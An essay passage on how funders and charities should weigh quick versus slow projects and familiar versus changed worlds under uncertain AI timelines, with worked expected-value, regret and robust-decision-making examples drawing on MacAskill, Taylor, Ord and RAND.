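Evaluators disagree widely about how long similar reforms last. Animal Charity Evaluators' figures for a cage-free campaign in Turkey imply about 14 years of impact, while Šimčikas would have chosen perhaps 40. Another evaluator's figures for the Middle East imply 8.8 years. None of them has watched a cage-free promise from beginning to end, and AI makes the record of older reforms less likely to resolve the disagreement.

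A charity can use the formula without choosing a rate. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good now and a slow one would do 3 units in ten years. The slow project is better if 3 × (1 − *h*)¹⁰ is more than 1, which is true when the annual risk *h* is below 10.4%. The charity only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

It should still allow for its uncertainty about the rate. At a constant 11%, the slow project is worth 3 × 0.31, or about 0.94 units, and narrowly loses. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the average is still 11%, but the slow project is worth 3 × 0.46, or about 1.4 units, and wins fairly comfortably.

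In 2026, one animal advocate guessed that transformative AI strengthens the case for quick projects over slow ones by a factor of perhaps three or four, but argued that it shouldn't rule slow ones out. If the quick project pays off in two years and the slow one in fifteen, that factor is equivalent to an extra risk of about 8% to 10% a year. A slow project that promised ten times as much good would still be the better choice. The advocate doubts that many slow projects have so large a lead, since shrimp stunning, a quick project, already looked competitive with them before considering AI.

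The advocate also argues that people learn faster from quick projects, and that some funders would refuse a project with a 5% chance of working as intended even if its expected value were higher. But if every funder moved to quick projects, a small field such as wild animal research could disappear, which would be a serious loss even if the research had only a 10% chance of remaining relevant over the next twenty years.

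This argument assumes that AI is less than 90% likely to change everything relevant to animal welfare within twenty years. If the risk is constant, that is less than about 10.9% a year. The 10% model that Anima's advisers mention gives an 88% chance of obsolescence over the same period, just under the 90% limit. So two people could both estimate the risk at "about 10% a year" and still disagree about whether the advocate's argument applies.

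## Should planners give priority to worlds that resemble the present?

Suppose a funder can aim her next grant at either of two worlds. She gives a probability of 0.3 to a world much like today's and 0.7 to a changed one. She understands the familiar world better, so a grant aimed at it should do more good if that world comes about. But a grant that would do 1 unit of good in the changed world has an expected value of 0.7, so the familiar-world grant is better only if it would do more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 units.

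If its leverage is three times as high, the familiar world should get her next grant (0.9 against 0.7), but it still shouldn't get her whole budget, because the best opportunities in any world run out. One common way to allow for this is to assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the effort aimed at a world adds the same amount of good. If a share *x* of the effort goes to the familiar world, the expected value is then

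0.3 × 3 × ln(*x*) + 0.7 × 1 × ln(1 − *x*).

This is highest when the last pound does equally well in both worlds, so that 0.9/*x* = 0.7/(1 − *x*). The familiar world gets 0.9/1.6, or 56% of the effort. With equal leverage it would get 30%, so tripling its leverage nearly doubles its share. (Some projects don't have returns like this. Half a bridge is useless, and a funder of bridges should finish one before starting another.)

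The 56% is a share of everyone's effort, not only hers. If other funders have already put 80% of the money into the familiar world, another pound spent there is worth 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, while a pound spent on the changed world is worth 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. She should then spend on the changed world, even though she finds it harder to plan for.

### Looking under the lamp

Planners make a mistake when they work on a familiar world because they know what to do there, without asking how likely that world is. This is like searching for a key under a street lamp because the light is better there, despite having lost it somewhere else.

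Good light is a sensible reason to start under the lamp if the key might be there. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the key is under the lamp and a 70% chance that it is in the dark. A minute's search in the right place finds it 60% of the time under the lamp and 20% of the time in the dark. The first minute succeeds with probability 18% under the lamp and 14% in the dark, so the searcher should begin under the lamp. If he finds nothing, the chance that the key is there falls to about 15%. A second minute under the lamp would then succeed only 9% of the time, against 17% in the dark, so he should move.

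Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, found that researchers can spend too long on options that early data show to be promising. Diseases whose early research found promising genetic targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases whose early research failed. In a laboratory experiment, telling people the value of an attractive but second-best project also led to fewer breakthroughs, because more people left the exploring to others and the group produced less new data.

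Something similar could happen among planners. The first organisation to work out how to act in a strange world does the hard part for the others, so each has a reason to wait. People looking for disease genes eventually learn whether they have found one, but people planning for 2045 may go years without learning whether their plans work. They can easily keep focusing on worlds that resemble the present without noticing that they have found nothing useful.

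The probabilities are also unstable. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Robert Wiblin describes making a video about why experts expected artificial general intelligence later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was swinging back. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research, while Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. These forecasts are of different events, so they may not conflict, but someone could reasonably plan around either. If the funder's probability for the familiar world rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the leverage it needs in that world falls from 4 times to 1.5 times its leverage in the changed world. Many grants would become worth making even though nobody had learned anything new about them.

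### What is success worth in each world?

In their note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect the 2027 world to look fairly similar to today's, with limited use of AI outside the software industry and no binding international agreements on AI. They estimate the leverage at each date but not how likely each date is.

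They distinguish two ways of doing good. People can make it less likely that AI takes over from humanity, or they can make the future better if it doesn't:

- Takeover impact = the reduction in takeover risk × the value of the future without a takeover.
- Trajectory impact = the increase in the value of that future × the probability of avoiding a takeover.

Preventing a takeover in 2027 achieves less if the future is then likely to go badly for some other reason. Arguments for focusing on short timelines tend to miss this because they consider only how much risk people could remove. To compare dates, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together. These were the probabilities that the world would avoid control by fewer than twenty people, that it would avoid other catastrophes, that enough people with good values would hold power, and that those people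 would reason and bargain well. For 2027, Taylor's figures give 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.21.

| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | 2035 relative to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 in fact multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

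MacAskill is far more pessimistic, mainly because he gives good enough values less than a 20% chance at every date. This matters little here because the comparison depends on the ratios between dates. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in a 2035 world would have more leverage in a 2027 world only if she could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. Both rate 2027 below 2035 largely because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower because China is more likely to be in the lead by then, and they expect a future shaped by authoritarian governments to be worse.

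MacAskill and Taylor's advice depends on what someone has to offer. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the 2027 condition, and should focus on early dates. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to train people or start organisations. If the transition is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers and still under control. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on dates more than ten years away, because they think humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then.

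These conclusions are tentative. They call their work a rough note, and Taylor describes some of her inputs as "illegible guesses". They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. They are more confident that people should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

Neither formula has a separate term for predictability, but predictability could affect the reduction in risk, since a plan that no longer fits the world won't reduce the risk much. Planners could account for this by multiplying what a plan would achieve if it fits by the chance that it fits. In the earlier example of the salt charity, a plan had a 0.66 probability of fitting the familiar world and, when the answers were moderately correlated, a 0.20 probability of fitting a changed world. If those figures also applied to 2027 and 2035, the same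 plan would remove 3.3 times as much expected risk in 2027 as in 2035, more than the 1.29 or 1.54 times required. That difference would favour 2027 even for some funders.

But that penalty applies only to a plan that has to be fixed now. The world of 2035 looks unfamiliar from 2026, but someone choosing grants in 2033 will probably foresee it about as well as people today foresee 2028. A funder who saves her money until then avoids most of the penalty, as long as she still has the money and enough time to spend it. MacAskill and Taylor also expect people to understand AI strategy better if AI arrives later. The extra term would therefore count heavily against writing detailed instructions for 2035 today, and much less against saving money or training people who can write them later.

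Planners also risk counting the same uncertainty twice. A researcher who says she could remove only 1 point of risk in 2035 may have chosen a low number because she doesn't know what that world will be like. Multiplying that estimate by 0.20 would penalise the later date again.

### Early dates and familiar worlds

People who favour planning for early dates usually have other reasons as well. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the risks, and those risks may be higher because the world is less prepared. Work aimed at an early date often stays useful if AI comes late. Planners can also change course if an early date passes, but they can't go back to prepare for one they missed.

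Most of these reasons would hold even if the near future were hard to predict. Conversely, if the world of 2045 is still familiar because AI stalled, governments will have had nearly two decades to prepare, so an extra researcher might add little. A planner persuaded by the argument from neglect should favour early dates, and will favour familiar worlds only because earlier worlds are usually more familiar.

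The argument from risk also depends on how pessimistic someone is. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 5% risk if it arrives late. The early world then contributes 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points, to the overall risk and the late world contributes 4, so two-thirds of the risk comes from the early world even though it is less likely. But someone who puts the early risk at 99% and the late risk at 60% might prefer to work on the late world, where there is more hope of changing the outcome.

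Whether work done for one future is useful in another depends partly on how closely those futures resemble the present. Recruiting school pupils, or standing for a local council in the hope of reaching national office, achieves little if AI arrives in three years. Research on the inner workings of AI models could help whether AI arrives in three years or fifteen, but research on today's models will transfer only if developers keep using similar methods, which is less likely the later AI arrives.

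*Timelines to what?* combines neglect and easier planning in a single number. It takes Greenblatt's estimate of when the important decisions will happen and multiplies each period's share by a guess at leverage.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
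| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

With the weights applied, the years after 2036 drop from first place to last. The weights came from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving on a slightly different question, and according to the essay they may be totally wrong.

The essay uses them to decide whether someone should take a master's degree in public policy. The student would do no other work in 2027 and 2028, then be 40% more effective until 2036. If we ignore leverage, the degree is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20), or 63 points, and starting work immediately is worth 15 + 25 + 20, or 60. If work before 2029 has three times the leverage, starting immediately is worth 90 points and the degree is still worth 63, so the degree is clearly worse.

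A multiplier of 1.2 makes the two equal, so the student only needs to know whether early work is at least 20% more valuable, not whether the right figure is 2 or 5 or how much of it comes from easier planning. In many decisions about priority, the threshold may be far enough from anyone's best guess that a crude estimate will do.

Another argument for early dates is that people can still work on later dates after the early ones pass. Suppose 500 people are working on AI safety in 2023 and nobody else will ever join them. They think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043, so they want each date to get the same amount of work. If 2033 passes without it, all 500 will spend the next ten years on 2043, giving it 5,000 years of work. To match that, they have to spend all of the first decade on 2033. If they split the first decade evenly, the early date gets 2,500 years of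 work and the late one 7,500.

With equal leverage and logarithmic returns, spending the whole decade on 2033 is also the best choice. But the example assumes that a year of work is worth the same whenever someone does it. Suppose instead that each year spent on recruiting and training in the first decade adds two years of work in the second. The best plan is then to spend 75% of the first decade on 2033 and 25% on recruiting, which gives the early date 3,750 years of work and the late one 7,500. Such a return is plausible. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Even 10% a year is a 2.6-fold increase over a decade, though some of that growth would happen without deliberate recruiting.

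### Ord's case for a portfolio

Ord accepts that early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and academics should do more to hedge against it. But in his essay for Forethought, he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and may be betting on an early date.

He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He once thought AI was too close for him to write another. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. That loss is modest, because a person's best project is often several times better than their next best. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their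 best about half the time after accounting for AI. He also concedes that the current neglect of AI safety can be a stronger reason to favour quick work than the chance that slow work comes too late.

In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord adds that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value because AI arrives first, and still be worth doing if it would otherwise have ten times the impact. People dread having wasted years on something that AI made pointless, but Ord replies that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was bad.

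Some of the slow projects he has in mind make sense only if the world changes. He says there is no point trying to build a European or international alternative to American AI if AI arrives in two years, but that doing so could be the most important thing to work on if it takes ten. Mass unemployment might also make slowing AI down popular with voters. A planner who considered only what today's politics allows would miss both possibilities.

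Ord wants people to divide the possible dates among themselves rather than each prepare for all of them. He compares the problem to a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. An eruption this year would leave time only for an evacuation plan, while one in ten years would leave time to build earthworks that could divert the lava. The town should work on both, but the same people don't have to do both. Delaney similarly suggests that people already in important government posts or at AI companies should concentrate on very early dates and that school pupils should concentrate on later ones, even if they all agree on how likely each date is.

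Familiarity can therefore be a good reason for one person to specialise without being a good reason for everyone to do so. Someone who knows the present health minister well should probably use that connection now, but if every charity does the same, nobody will be ready for her successor.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

All these calculations need a probability for each world, and people often can't agree on one. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method developed at RAND, an American research organisation, for making decisions anyway. They call it robust decision making. Instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails. The work goes in a cycle:

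1. The people making the decision list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, to see how each plan does in each future.
3. They look for the combinations of conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. The decision-makers weigh up ways to fix the weaknesses, change the plan and go round again until they are satisfied.

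In 2007, RAND analysts tested a southern California water agency's 25-year plan in 200 possible futures. The plan relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. The analysts counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than expected, including the cost of any shortages. It failed in about 120 of the futures, mostly because of three things that were manageable alone but happened together: less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

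The agency then considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap grew too large. That alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. It chose a version with some extra recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25. Much of the improvement came from deciding in advance what to watch for and how to respond, which didn't require predicting the climate.

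Leaving out a factor because it is hard to predict can be worse than guessing. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had no way to represent uncertainty about whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners, so they assumed it would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues tried every level of compensation from nothing to full, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. Planners make a similar assumption when they plan for a world like the present because they can't predict how it will change.

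The 200 futures all came from one model of one region's water, so they varied only in ways that its builders had thought to include. A plan that does well in all of them could still fail in a very different future, after a structural change that the model left out. Failing in 120 of the 200 futures also doesn't mean that a plan has a 60% chance of failing, since nobody claims that the futures are equally likely.

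Most charities can't afford to build such a model, but they can borrow a simpler part of the method. The approach draws on assumption-based planning, in which people look for assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were false (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). The salt charity's plan relies on the assumption that the health minister sets food standards. The charity could watch for trade talks that might change this, argue for keeping the power in the ministry, and get to know officials at the international body that might take over.

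### Three plans and two worlds

Suppose a charity can afford one of three plans. The tailored plan uses everything the charity knows about today's institutions. The robust plan fits those institutions less closely so that it can work in more than one world. Flexible capacity means saving money and training staff now, then deciding later how to use them. The numbers are invented units of good.

| Plan | Similar world | Changed world | Most it can fall short of the best plan |
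|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored plan | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Robust plan | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Flexible capacity | 4 | 8 | 6 |

If the similar world has probability *p*, the tailored plan is worth 10*p*, the robust plan 6 + *p*, and flexible capacity 8 − 4*p*. Flexible capacity is best when *p* is below 0.4, the tailored plan is best when it is above about 0.67, and the robust plan is best in between. Two board members who put *p* at 0.45 and 0.65 should therefore choose the same plan, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement about AI timelines. The funder at the start of this section, who put *p* at 0.3, should choose flexible capacity, even though the tailored plan in the similar world has the highest value of any plan in either world.

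The last column gives each plan's maximum regret, the largest gap between what it achieves and what the best plan for that world would have achieved. The robust plan is never more than 3 units short, which makes it attractive to someone who has no idea what *p* is. But choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret does not depend on probabilities. If the charity has good evidence that *p* is 0.9, the tailored plan is worth 9 and the robust one 6.9, and it would be foolish to give up 2.1 units to guard against a one in ten chance.

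The charity might also split its money. If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, putting half into the tailored plan and half into flexible capacity gives 7 units in the similar world and 4 in the changed one. The robust plan also gives 7 in the similar world, so it beats the split only if it gives more than 4 in the changed one. If the true figure were 2 instead of 6, the robust plan would not be the best choice at any value of *p*, and the charity would do better with Ord's approach of backing specialists.

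The charity can estimate the first column from trials and experience, but much of the second column, which gives the payoffs in the changed world, is guesswork. Flexible capacity might do 4 units of good there instead of 8, perhaps because AI has made the charity's trained staff redundant. The robust plan would then beat it in both worlds. A charity can spend months refining the 10 in the table because it has evidence for that figure, even though its decision depends more on whether the 6 and the 8 are roughly right.
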